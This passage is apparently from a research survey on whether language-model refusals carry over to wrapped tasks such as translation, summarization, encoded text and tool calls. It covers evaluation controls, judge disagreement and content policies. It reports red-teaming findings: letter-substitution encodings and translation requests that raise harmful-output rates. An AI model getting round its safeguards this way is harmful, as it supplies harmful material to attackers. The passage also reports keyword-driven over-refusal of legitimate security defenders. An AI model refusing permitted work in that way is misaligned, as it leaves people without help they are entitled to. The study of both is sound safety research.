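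Testing harmless requests also helps show whether the model has become more willing to do everything. In a test described in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four commercial models fetched a web page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. For harmless requests to summarize a page, the rate was about 95% in both languages. The gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 points in English to 22.0 in Igbo. This is good evidence that the models became less selective, but it does not rule out a general increase in willingness, because a rate of 95% has little room to rise. The control is more informative when the model declines a fair number of harmless requests to begin with.

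Finally, harmless requests show how often the judge flags harmless behavior by mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried an automatic judge of harmful answers, but it flagged 61–70% of the responses to harmless plain-text prompts, so they reported only refusal rates. Gupta and colleagues' rules for spotting unsafe tool calls flagged only 1.4–3.4% of the harmless runs.

### Prompts of the same length

A wrapped prompt is usually longer than a bare one, and the extra text alone might weaken a refusal, for example by making the harmful part a smaller share of the prompt. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that responses tended to be somewhat less stable when prompts had more sentences (r = −0.21).

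To control for length, the tester adds neutral text to the bare request until the two prompts are equally long, keeping the request in the same position as in the wrapped prompt. At the bakery, the tester could paste in a page about opening hours and delivery areas before asking how to make the moonberry tart. If the assistant refuses this long prompt as often as the short one but translates the recipe card, length does not explain the difference. This control matters most for tool calls, because tool specifications (the descriptions of available tools in the model's input) can be much longer than the request.

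Text added to match the length should not resemble a task, or the control becomes a wrapper itself. Matching the length also doesn't remove other differences between prompts. For instance, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording, because their prompts with tools also name specific tools.

### Can the model do the task?

A model that cannot do the wrapped task will rarely produce a harmful result, however weak its refusals are. The tester should therefore check that the model does the task well on harmless material.

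Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote prompts using invertible transformations, which are rules that can be reversed exactly to recover the original text. The main one gave each letter a fixed replacement. They measured the model's utility (its scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics questions) and its alignment failures (the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely) before and after the transformation. They decoded the replies before scoring them.

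GPT-4.1 mini initially gave no harmful answers to the transformed requests, but it also scored 0% on all three sets of ordinary questions when they were transformed, because it could not decode them. After Li and colleagues trained it on transformed text, its scores on these questions rose close to its plain-text scores. It scored 53.0% on general knowledge, compared with 62.7% in plain text, and slightly higher than in plain text on science and mathematics. Its rate of harmful answers was 13.3% in plain text and 74.3% in transformed text.

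Gemini 3 Flash needed only examples of the code in the prompt, with no training. Its scores stayed within 7.3 points of the originals, but its harmful rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful rate rose from 0% to 12.0%. Li and colleagues use the term alignment–utility asymmetry for this pattern, in which the transformation weakens refusals more than it weakens the ability to do useful work.

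Part of the increase for GPT-4.1 mini probably comes from its training, which included some transformed harmful examples. Li and colleagues checked this with an older model, Llama3-8B. After training without harmful examples, it answered 40.3% of transformed harmful requests unsafely, compared with 1.7% of plain ones. When the training included harmful examples, it answered 67.7% of the transformed requests unsafely. So the gap between transformed and plain requests can arise without harmful examples in training, but including them widens it.

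These transformations are encodings, not task wrappers, so the results don't show how well refusals carry over to translation or tool calls. But the method suits wrappers well. A tester can measure how well the model translates harmless recipes or fills in harmless forms, and report any drop in quality alongside any drop in refusals.

The ordinary questions should require the same skills as the harmful requests. When Li and colleagues inserted errors into the transformed text, Llama3-8B's scores on ordinary questions fell to 10% or less, but it still answered 60.7% of harmful requests unsafely. A model probably has to read every word of a mathematics question correctly to answer it, but it can respond harmfully after understanding only the gist of a request. A model that fails a capability check may therefore still understand enough to give harmful answers.

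### When a harmless answer is not a refusal

A small model may neither refuse a request nor answer it harmfully, as the audit of answers in Igbo and Swahili showed. The example of 100 requests left out this possibility. *Disentangling Language Effects*, which reports the audit, also covered Chinese and Hindi in it. The researchers gave models harmful requests in English along with a web page in another language, and told them to answer in the page's language. An automated auditor then sorted the answers that the main judge had labelled non-harmful.

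In 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi, from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The auditor considered the remaining 8.5% at least partly harmful. The boundaries are debatable, because a vague answer can be a failed attempt or a deliberate way of withholding help. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%. No human checked the auditor's labels. But refusals made up 70–91% of the non-harmful answers from the larger and commercial models in the same audit, so the problem is greatest for models that struggle with the task.

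A separate test supports this explanation. The researchers asked the models to state the goal of each harmful request. The small models identified it correctly 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0–48.4% of the time in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A model would be very unlikely to refuse a request whose purpose it had missed.

Counting failed attempts as refusals understates the raw drop but doesn't affect the conditioned divergence. Suppose that 16 of the 56 wrapped responses that looked like continued refusals in the example were actually failed attempts. The conditioned divergence remains 30%, because the number of harmful answers has not changed. But the model refuses only 46 wrapped requests in all, so the raw drop rises from 18 to 34 points. Only 40 of the original 80 refusals carried over, or 50% instead of 70%. It is safest to report the shares of refusals, harmful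 answers and other responses separately.

Tool calls raise the same issue, since a model that rarely uses tools has few chances to misuse them. Gupta and colleagues note that the model with the lowest divergence in their study called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but also for only 40% of harmless ones.

### When the answer repeats harmful text

Judges often disagree about how to score responses to wrapped requests, because a faithful translation or edit of a harmful text is also harmful, even though the user supplied the original. Some judges score what the output says, while others score what the model did, which was only to translate or edit.

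Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, give a mild example. A user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translates it accurately. The automatic judge YuFeng-XGuard labels the response safe, but another, MD-Judge, labels it unsafe. Yang and colleagues side with MD-Judge because their rules count a faithful translation of harmful content as unsafe unless it comes with criticism or a similar safeguard.

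That rule is reasonable for a company that does not want its product to publish such sentences. It is less suited to measuring whether a refusal carries over, because the user already had the sentence. The two judges may therefore be measuring different things, so their disagreement does not mean that either is wrong.

The disagreement extends beyond translation. Yang and colleagues compared seven judges with reference labels in seven categories of harm. When they rewrote the requests using 21 methods, including translation, role-play and structured output, disagreement with the labels rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. The best judge caught 63.5% of the unsafe responses to rewritten requests, and the worst caught 23.1%. Other AI models produced most of the reference labels, and experts checked only a sample, so these figures may partly reflect mistakes in the labels.

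A judge that is less accurate on wrapped responses can create or hide a difference between the two halves of a matched pair. Suppose a model answers 30% of requests harmfully in both versions. The judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses in each, but catches 90% of harmful answers to bare requests and only 60% of harmful answers to wrapped ones. The measured rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5% for bare requests and 0.6 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 21.5% for wrapped ones. The wrapper appears to reduce harmful answers by 9 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

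The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the measured rate of harmful responses. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rates varied most for requests about copyright, by 39.6 percentage points. For those requests, the judge has to decide whether a copy or close paraphrase of existing text is harmful, much as it does with a translation.

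Testers should therefore use the same judge and instructions for bare and wrapped responses, and have people check a sample of each. Zhou and colleagues did this for different languages. Their judge agreed with a human annotator about unsafe answers almost as well in Chinese (kappa 0.82) as in English (0.92). They also showed the judge the original harmful request each time.

It also helps to split the judge's question in two. For the Portuguese recipe card, the judge could say whether the translation contains the moonberry recipe, and then whether it gives the customer anything she did not already have. The translation plainly contains the recipe, but whether it gives her anything new depends on whether she can read Portuguese, which the judge can determine only if the prompt includes that information.

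## Translation, summarization and editing of harmful text

Translation, summarization and editing are transformation tasks, in which the model reworks text the user supplies. They are suited to testing task wrappers because a tester can keep the text the same and change only the instruction. Two large studies did this and got opposite results on translation of harmful text, which was the task models refused most often in the first study but the one that most often produced harmful output in the second.

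### Eight prompts on Llama 2

The older study, *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used models that are now outdated. To get texts that a model with safety training would refuse to write, Fu and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and used optimized strings to make Llama 2 and Vicuna answer them. They discarded answers that were repetitive or not in English, which left 6,985 documents.

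Fu and colleagues gave these documents to Llama 2 with seven ordinary instructions, and once with no instruction. They counted a document as processed if the response contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Many of the documents answer the same request, so the fairest figures come from a subset of 1,000 that they chose to cover different topics.

| Task | Documents processed by Llama 2 |
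|---|---|
| Summarize | 31.6% |
| Restore capital letters | 24.3% |
| Label the sentiment | 19.2% |
| No instruction | 17.2% |
| Label the topic | 17.0% |
| Predict the next sentence | 11.3% |
| Answer a question about the document | 10.2% |
| Translate into Chinese | 10.1% |

Compared with giving no instruction (the baseline row), asking for a summary nearly doubled the share of documents that Llama 2 processed, while asking for a translation reduced it. The pattern was similar when Fu and colleagues averaged over five wordings of each instruction, so it doesn't depend on one template.

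Llama 2 refused to give a harmless sentiment label to about 81% of the documents but refused to summarize just over two thirds of them, so its refusals did not match how much the user stood to gain. The alarming text probably caused most of the refusals in every row, and the task then raised or lowered the rate. Fu and colleagues suspect that the differences arise because training taught models to be useful on many tasks but to refuse mainly in chat.

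Fu and colleagues also tested Gemini Pro on 100 documents. When they started a new chat for each document, it summarized 42 and translated 39, a difference that could easily be chance. When they gave it all the documents in one continuous chat, it summarized 28 and translated only 4. But the results within that chat were not independent, because they had found elsewhere that doing one task on a harmful text can make a model less likely to refuse the next. The gap between summarization and translation is therefore well established only for Llama 2.

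Searching for refusal phrases is especially risky with translation, because a model may refuse in the target language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, reports that an English phrase detector missed a refusal written in Swahili. In Fu and colleagues' test, Gemini sometimes refused in Chinese. If Llama 2 also refused in Chinese, the phrase search counted some of its refusals as translations, and it translated less than 10.1% of the documents.

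### Nine tasks on newer models

Chu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had a model without safety training write 2,500 answers to 500 harmful questions, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged as harmful. The answers averaged about 311 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a few paragraphs at most.

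Each of nine models received every text with each of nine instructions, producing 12,213 responses per model. The harmful-response rate is the share of texts for which the Moderation API flagged the model's output. The table shows the average rate over all nine models and the rate for Qwen3, an open model that was among those that complied most often.

| Task | What the model had to do | Average of nine models | Qwen3 |
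|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate the text into traditional Chinese | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Summarization | Write a detailed summary in bullet points | 40.0% | 74.0% |
| Explanation | Explain the text with examples | 35.2% | 77.2% |
| Story writing | Write a story based on the text | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Polishing | Polish the text | 31.9% | 41.6% |
| Extension | Complete and extend the text | 26.8% | 43.3% |
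| Dissemination | Suggest ways to spread the text's content to the public | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Style writing | Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| Topic writing | Write posts about the same group on the text's topic | 7.1% | 0.4% |

Models differed even more than tasks did. Averaged over the nine tasks, the rate was 4.3% for Llama 3, 8.7% for Llama 2, 11.8% for Gemma, 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 43.2% for Vicuna, 43.8% for Qwen3 and 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3 had the lowest rate, but its exact figure is uncertain because Chu and colleagues also report an average of 0.178 harmful responses per text across the nine tasks, or 2.0%.

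GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models do not necessarily produce less harmful output in these tasks. This may reflect a developer's decision that the model should translate such texts, rather than a failure of training.

Averages also hide large differences between models on a single task. In Chu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 41.4% for style writing, higher than its 33.2% for extending the text. This contradicts their statement that rates for style writing and topic writing stayed below 1% for every model except Vicuna.

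How often the tasks led to harmful output also depended on the kind of harm in the text. Texts with graphic violence led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for hateful texts. For GPT-5.2, texts in the general violence category did so in 7.3 of the nine.

Because a model wrote the texts, they might not resemble what people really post. Chu and colleagues checked this by having a model rewrite harmful posts from the forum 4chan and comparing 184 originals with their rewrites. Both versions led to harmful output at almost the same rate. For GPT-5.2, the originals did so in an average of 3.3 of the nine tasks and the rewrites in 3.2.

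### Asking the model to check the text first

Chu and colleagues also looked for features of the prompt that change the rate. These experiments used 94 hateful texts and six older models, and people rather than the Moderation API labelled the outputs.

The largest effect came from telling the model to check whether the text was acceptable before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the rates for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo were below 5%. The models nearly always refused the texts they had judged harmful and translated the others. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize harmful text but don't always do so while performing a task.

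This is plausible, but telling a model to check for violations also suggests that the user expects a refusal. The experiment included no harmless texts, so it doesn't show how many acceptable translations the check would have blocked. A cautious model might start refusing to translate crime novels and news reports. Repeating the experiment on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which it left out, would also be useful.

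Telling the models to skip any safety check made little difference to five of the six, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose by 23.4 percentage points. Perhaps it was already doing something like a check without being asked.

The share of the document that was harmful also affected compliance. Chu and colleagues built documents of about 1,000 tokens from harmful and harmless passages. For Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, the compliance rate was 29 to 49 percentage points higher when a tenth of the document was harmful than when all of it was. Repeating a text to make it longer had little effect on most models, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 became more likely to comply as the text approached their maximum input length. Testers who add neutral text to match the length of two prompts should therefore keep the harmful share equal too, because the padding may otherwise weaken the refusal.

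### Why the studies disagree about translation

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Let p be the share of texts that a model processes, and let f be the share of the processed outputs that a judge flags as harmful. If the judge never flags a refusal, the harmful-response rate is

h = p × f.

Fu and colleagues mainly report p, while Chu and colleagues mainly report h. The two measures can rank tasks differently even when calculated from the same responses. Suppose a model translates 50% of a set of texts, and the judge flags 95% of the translations. The model also writes new posts on the topic for 90% of the texts, and the judge flags 8% of those posts. The model is more willing to write posts as measured by p (90% against 50%), but translation looks far worse as measured by h (47.5% against 7.2%).

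The same response can also count differently in the two studies. Chu and colleagues describe models that decline to translate a text and then offer a "more polite" version that is still harmful. A list of refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, while a classifier of harmful text would flag it as harmful.

But the difference in counting cannot explain the whole disagreement. On the 1,000 varied documents, Llama 2 translated 10.1% and summarized 31.6%. Even if a judge flagged every translation, summarization would have the higher h unless the judge flagged fewer than a third of the summaries. That is unlikely, because Fu and colleagues also scored the outputs for harm, and summaries scored among the highest. By either measure, Llama 2 was probably more vulnerable to summarization requests than to translation requests.

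Qwen3, by contrast, translated at least 95.6% of Chu and colleagues' texts, because f cannot exceed 1 and p must therefore be at least as large as h. By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated at least 79.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at least 61.4%. Language models do not all share Llama 2's strong tendency to refuse translation.

The two studies also used different documents. Fu and colleagues' texts were answers to requests that models with safety training refuse, and Llama 2 itself had written some of them under attack. Chu and colleagues' collection includes sexual content and descriptions of violence, which they found models handle less cautiously than hate. Separating the effect of the documents from that of the models would require running the same documents through both sets of models.

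Both studies used Chinese as the target language, so the choice of language does not explain why they disagree, though it may have affected the rates. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic languages, describes an English sentence about an exploding apartment that a model translated correctly into Polish but that triggered a safety filter when the target was Czech. Such cases were rare, at 0.55% of translations for GPT-3.5 and 0.12% for PaLM 2, but nearly all the sentences were harmless. A test with several target languages would show whether a high or low rate holds for translation in general or only for one language pair.

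### Is a translation harmful by construction?

A skeptic could call Chu and colleagues' translation result circular, because the Moderation API flagged all 1,357 texts before translation and also classified the outputs. If it works as well in Chinese as in English, it should flag every accurate translation, so a high rate of flagged outputs would show only that the model translated the text.

This is mostly right. The classifier flagged Qwen3's translations of 95.6% of the texts, so f was close to 1 for that model. The translation rate is best read as an estimate of p, which is how often the model did the task. It still separates willing models from unwilling ones, because a model that refuses produces no translation for the classifier to flag. Llama 3 averaged 4.3% over nine tasks, so its translation rate cannot have been above 39%, even if it produced no harmful output in the other eight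 tasks.

The objection is more serious for comparisons between tasks. A model asked to write posts about an invented ethnic group can follow the instruction and still produce something mild. The 7.1% rate for topic writing may therefore reflect many compliant but harmless responses, which makes it a poor measure of how often models refused. Polishing is similarly ambiguous. Qwen3 produced harmful output for 95.6% of the texts when translating but only 41.6% when polishing. It may have refused to polish more often, or it may have toned the texts down as it edited them. Chu and colleagues do not report refusals separately, so their results do not show which happened.

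The classifier may also have missed harmful translations. People labelled all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's translations of the 94 hateful texts as harmful, but for the same model and category, the classifier found an average of only 1.3 harmful outputs per text across all nine tasks. The prompts were not identical in the two experiments, but unless the other eight tasks produced almost nothing harmful, the classifier must have missed many hateful translations. The low rate for hate might then be partly due to the classifier's poor recognition of hate in Chinese.

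Models may also soften harmful text when they translate it, which complicates scoring. Fu and colleagues' method counts a softened translation as processed, while Chu and colleagues' method may count it as harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* used translated harmful requests to train a classifier, and had a second model reject any translation that toned down the original. Checking for softening is hard in less common languages. In a trial with Amharic, the second model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate.

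The simplest remedy is to report p and f separately. If the bakery's assistant translated 90 of 100 recipe cards but left out the oven temperature in 40 of those translations, a single rate of 50% for complete translations would not show that it refused only 10 cards.

### Later tests of translation and editing

No later study repeats either experiment exactly, but several have measured refusals in similar tasks. Maskey and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had its highest refusal rate in translation, which resembles Fu and colleagues' results for Llama 2. This is weak support, because the translation figure comes from few prompts and the number of texts varied between tasks.

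The same model refused far less often on ordinary social media posts. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), it declined to translate up to 8% of the posts in two collections when told to preserve profanity, and at most 4% in two others. The two collections with lower rates were a set of reactions to football matches and a set already filtered to remove explicit content. The model refused noticeably more often when the prompt asked it to preserve profanity.

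Refusal rates in editing tasks depend strongly on the text being edited. In detoxification, a model rewrites an offensive message so that it is no longer offensive. A refusal is normally a mistake, because the output is less harmful than the input. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on three English collections of offensive messages and found refusal rates between 2.7% and 32.5%. Mixtral, an open model, had the lowest rate on one collection (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%), although the task was the same. This is probably because the second collection names many more social groups, and models may treat those names as a sign of harm.

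That difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring tasks in Chu and colleagues' results. Comparing a translation rate from one study with a summarization rate from another is therefore almost meaningless unless both tasks use the same texts.

In *Cross-Task Defense* (2024), researchers trained early Llama models to refuse harmful documents in one transformation task, then tested whether the models also refused them in four others. Training on summarization carried over best. Restoring capital letters was the hardest task to protect, and even models trained on that task blocked only about 30% of harmful documents. This suggests that refusals can carry over between tasks that handle a document in similar ways, but not equally well to all of them.

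### Moderation and classification

A model that refuses to process harmful text can hinder people trying to remove it. Moderators often translate comments into English so that an English classifier can check them for abuse. If the translation model refuses, the comment never reaches the classifier.

Researchers at Meta encountered this problem in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), which compares ways of detecting abuse in 17 languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the toxic comments. They trained the underlying model further on ordinary translation data, and refusals fell in every language. People then examined a sample of comments that an automatic detector had marked as refused and found that the further-trained model had translated all of them.

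The same check found errors in the detector. All the responses it had marked as refusals in German and Thai were refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam and 40% in Levantine Arabic. Raw refusal rates for less common languages could therefore be more than twice the true rates.

Training on translation was enough to remove the refusals, even though the method did not include instructions to accept harmful text. This fits the idea that whether a model refuses depends on which tasks it was trained on. The result also means that two versions of the same model can give opposite results in a translation test, so testers should say exactly which version they used.

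Researchers have studied classification less. Llama 2 refused to label the sentiment or topic of most harmful documents, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused to label sentiment in Maskey and colleagues' test. Both models are old and small. Chu and colleagues, who tested the newest models, did not include a classification task as a control.

### The missing bare request

Neither of the main studies measured matched pairs. Fu and colleagues come closer, since they collected texts that models with safety training refuse to write. But they did not report how often Llama 2 refused the original 520 requests in the same test, and answering a question is a different task from summarizing an answer the user already has. Chu and colleagues give no rate for bare requests, so Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 61.4% for translation cannot be turned into a raw drop or a conditioned divergence.

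Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, used a different baseline for models from 2024, giving them each instruction both with a long document and on its own. They collected 1,543 documents, averaging 5,424 words, and had people write an instruction for each that was likely to produce a harmful response. The tasks included summarizing, rewriting and answering questions. GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of the instructions on their own and 40.4% with the document. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 94.0% and 76.8%.

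Adding the document probably caused only part of these drops. With the document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. If a model gives a safe answer 80% of the time and the two tries are independent, both answers will be safe 64% of the time, so the rate would fall by 16 points even if the document had no effect. An instruction to summarize a document also makes little sense when the document is missing, and a confused reply would count as safe, which would raise the safe rate without the document.

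Chu and colleagues' materials would allow a better test. Their 1,357 texts are answers to known questions, so a tester could ask each model those questions directly, then have it translate, summarize and polish the answers to the ones it refuses.

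## When a wrapped request should be refused

Suppose a model refuses to write a harmful text but translates one that a user pastes in. The refusal did not carry over to translation, but that is a failure only if the model should have refused to translate the text. Some people judge such a request by the text itself, others by what the output adds to what the user already has, and others by what the user wants it for.

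### Judging by content

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it finds harmful material in the user's text, even if the task is innocent. They reason that conscientious people do this, and that a model aligned with human values should too. Their main example is a professional translator. They write that the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) requires translators to refuse material on weapon production. They also cite a man convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, in part for translating extremist books and videos into English for a website.

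IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* supports this position less than Chu and colleagues suggest, because it mentions neither weapons nor refusal. Under the relevant article, members should avoid practices that could encourage harm to the public interest, the law or the profession. Translating weapon instructions for someone who plans to build the weapon would plainly break this rule, but translating them for the police would not, so whether a translation breaks the rule depends on its consequences as well as the text's content. Chu and colleagues also expect a conscientious person to report harmful material, whereas the code requires members to keep clients' material confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable.

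Other codes stress fidelity. The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* (2020) lists a duty to convey meaning "faithfully, accurately, and impartially". A Finnish code published by SKTL, an association of translators and interpreters, requires interpreters to leave nothing out and to keep their opinions from affecting their work. These duties govern how to do a job but don't settle whether to accept it.

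Some writers on translation reject the idea of a neutral translator. *How ethical are codes of ethics?* treats every translator as having a worldview that shapes the work. *The Ethics of Non-Translation* advises translators to decline texts that offend their conscience, such as a public figure's contemptuous speech about minorities. But a newspaper that wanted to expose the speech would need that translation. The profession therefore has no single rule for a model to copy. The comparison is also imperfect because a client refused by one translator can hire another, while a widely used model applies the same standard to every user.

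### Judging by what the output adds

The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, instead sets different rules for different categories of content. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model must never produce prohibited content, even by translating a text the user supplies. Only sexual content involving minors falls into this category. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for making weapons or drugs, and sensitive content includes erotica and gore. A model may translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode, format or correct the grammar of restricted or sensitive text if the user has provided it directly.

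Even under this exception, the model may not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions for something harmful. It may not fetch the text from a link. The exception covers only information, so a model may not carry out a forbidden action as a "translation" of a user's document.

The exception was already among the rules in the early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. When OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, it wrote in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* that the Spec's principles still applied to both adults and teenagers.

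OpenAI reasons that reworking a text adds little risk if the user already has it, especially since many simpler tools can translate, format or spell-check. It also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation. By this reasoning, many of the translations that Chu and colleagues count against GPT-5.2 are what OpenAI wants the model to produce. But their results alone don't show that the model was following this policy, because the Spec is partly a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully match it.

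The argument is strongest when the user can already read and use the text. It is weaker for the bakery customer, who had the Portuguese recipe card but could not follow it. A translation can also reach new readers. The man convicted of supporting Al Qaeda already had the books and videos, but his translations made them available to people who read only English. The exception also covers summarization, but OpenAI does not include it among its examples of what simpler tools can do, and a good summary of a long, disorganized text may be much more useful to the user than the original.

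### Judging by purpose

Moderators, researchers, courts and security staff have to work with harmful text. A rule that ignores their purpose will either block their work or allow the same output to people who mean harm. But a model usually cannot check the purpose. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer.

The Model Spec takes stated intent into account mainly when the intent is bad. In one of its examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should calculate it. If the user adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build the bomb, the model should refuse the same calculation. But a user cannot obtain restricted content by claiming to be a researcher.

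This asymmetry is sensible because anyone can invent a good reason for a request, while few people would falsely claim a bad one. But a model following the Spec will sometimes refuse a real researcher, and a dishonest user can avoid being refused for their plans by not mentioning them.

One alternative is to check the person instead of the prompt. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests and offers only to vetted professionals. The model completed 95% of the requests in OpenAI's own test, which asked for work such as bypassing authentication. Vetting gives much better evidence of purpose than a sentence in a prompt, but it does not help legitimate users outside the program.

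### Four hard cases

The views can be compared by estimating the expected harm of complying as

expected harm = q × a × s,

where q is the probability that the user intends harm, a is how much the output raises their chance of succeeding, and s is how bad the result would be. Judging by content gives most weight to s, judging by added capability to a, and judging by purpose to q. A small value for one factor is not enough if another is very large. If a translation adds a hundredth as much as full instructions would, but the harm is a thousand times worse, the expected harm is still ten times as high.

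The formula leaves out the benefits of complying and the issue of complicity. A translator, for example, may object to working on a text even if the client could easily find someone else. The table shows what each view implies when applied strictly and on its own.

| Case | By content | By added capability | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a threat for the person who received it | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
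| Translating a synthesis route for a dangerous substance | Refuse | Allow if the user could already follow the original | Depends on the user |
| Summarizing propaganda for a court | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Condensing scattered harmful notes into a usable plan | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the user |

The threat is the clearest problem for judging requests by content. A victim who asks for a translation needs to know what the message says, and the translation gives them no new means of hurting anyone. If the sender asks for the same threat in the victim's language, they already know what it says, but the translation lets them threaten someone they could not otherwise have reached. The two prompts might be identical. A model that sees only "translate this" has to choose one policy for both users, and helping victims is probably worth more than slightly inconveniencing senders who could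 use another translation tool.

The harm from translating the synthesis route depends largely on whether the user can read the original. Even a faithful translation may go beyond what the Model Spec is meant to allow, because translators often have to resolve ambiguities. If the recipe card gives the salt only as "1 spoon", a translator might work out from the other ingredients that it must be a teaspoon, which would make the translation easier to follow than the card. Resolving an ambiguity this way in a dangerous text would break the rule against clarifying instructions. Refusing to translate detailed synthesis routes seems reasonable because the possible harm is severe and the model cannot tell whether the user can read the original, although the Spec, read literally, permits a plain translation.

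A court needs an accurate account of propaganda, including the parts a cautious model would tend to leave out. A summary that softened a call to violence without saying so could mislead the judge. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Claude does not have to give its reasons for declining. The passage does not settle whether Claude should summarize the propaganda, but it rules out presenting a softened summary as complete.

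The label "summary" is most misleading when the request is to condense the notes. Every fact may come from the user, but selecting the useful ones and putting them in order is much of the work of making a plan. Judging by content can also miss the problem if each note looks harmless by itself. The Model Spec lists summarization as a permitted task, but it also forbids improving a user's plan for illicit activity, and that rule fits this case better. Investigators who had seized the notes might still need the plan, which is a good reason to give them vetted access but only a weak reason to provide the plan to every user.

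### The cost of refusing by keyword

A model that judges requests by their content can end up judging them by their vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all from defenders, in a competition where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 and now outdated.

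The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. These figures count vague, generic help as refusal. Refusal rates were highest for important defensive work, at 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware.

Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted existing prompts by keyword and did not write a neutral version of each, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Judging by the percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one of the words. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained such a word or a claim of authorization predicted refusals little better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt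 scored 0.827. The models were therefore probably reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests, and the vocabulary was one sign of that resemblance.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorized, for example by mentioning that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the refused prompts and tried again, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they reworded only prompts that a model had already refused, and the model might have accepted some of those on a second try without the change. The 50% refusal rate they report for prompts with both an alarming word and a claim of authorization comes from about 10 prompts.

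The study is therefore good evidence that these models often refused legitimate defenders, but weaker evidence about why they did. Newer models may have a similar problem, since GPT-5.5 failed to complete most of the authorized but risky-looking tasks in *AgentBoundary*.

### Criteria for security agents

Deciding when to refuse is harder for agents because they can carry out an attack as well as describe one. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the security company Irregular proposes five criteria for this decision. Experts rate each request as low, moderate or high on every criterion, ignoring the user's stated intent.

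Irregular's example is a request to extract credentials from a cloud system and delete the audit logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with another that differed only in the stated intent.

| Criterion | What the experts estimate | Rating of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the agent would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker | Moderate |
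| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the response would improve the user's defences | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often ordinary users would ask for this | Low |

A developer can turn the ratings into a policy. One of Irregular's example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would rule out the request about credentials, which meets neither condition. Irregular warns that such a strict policy would also block many useful defensive requests.

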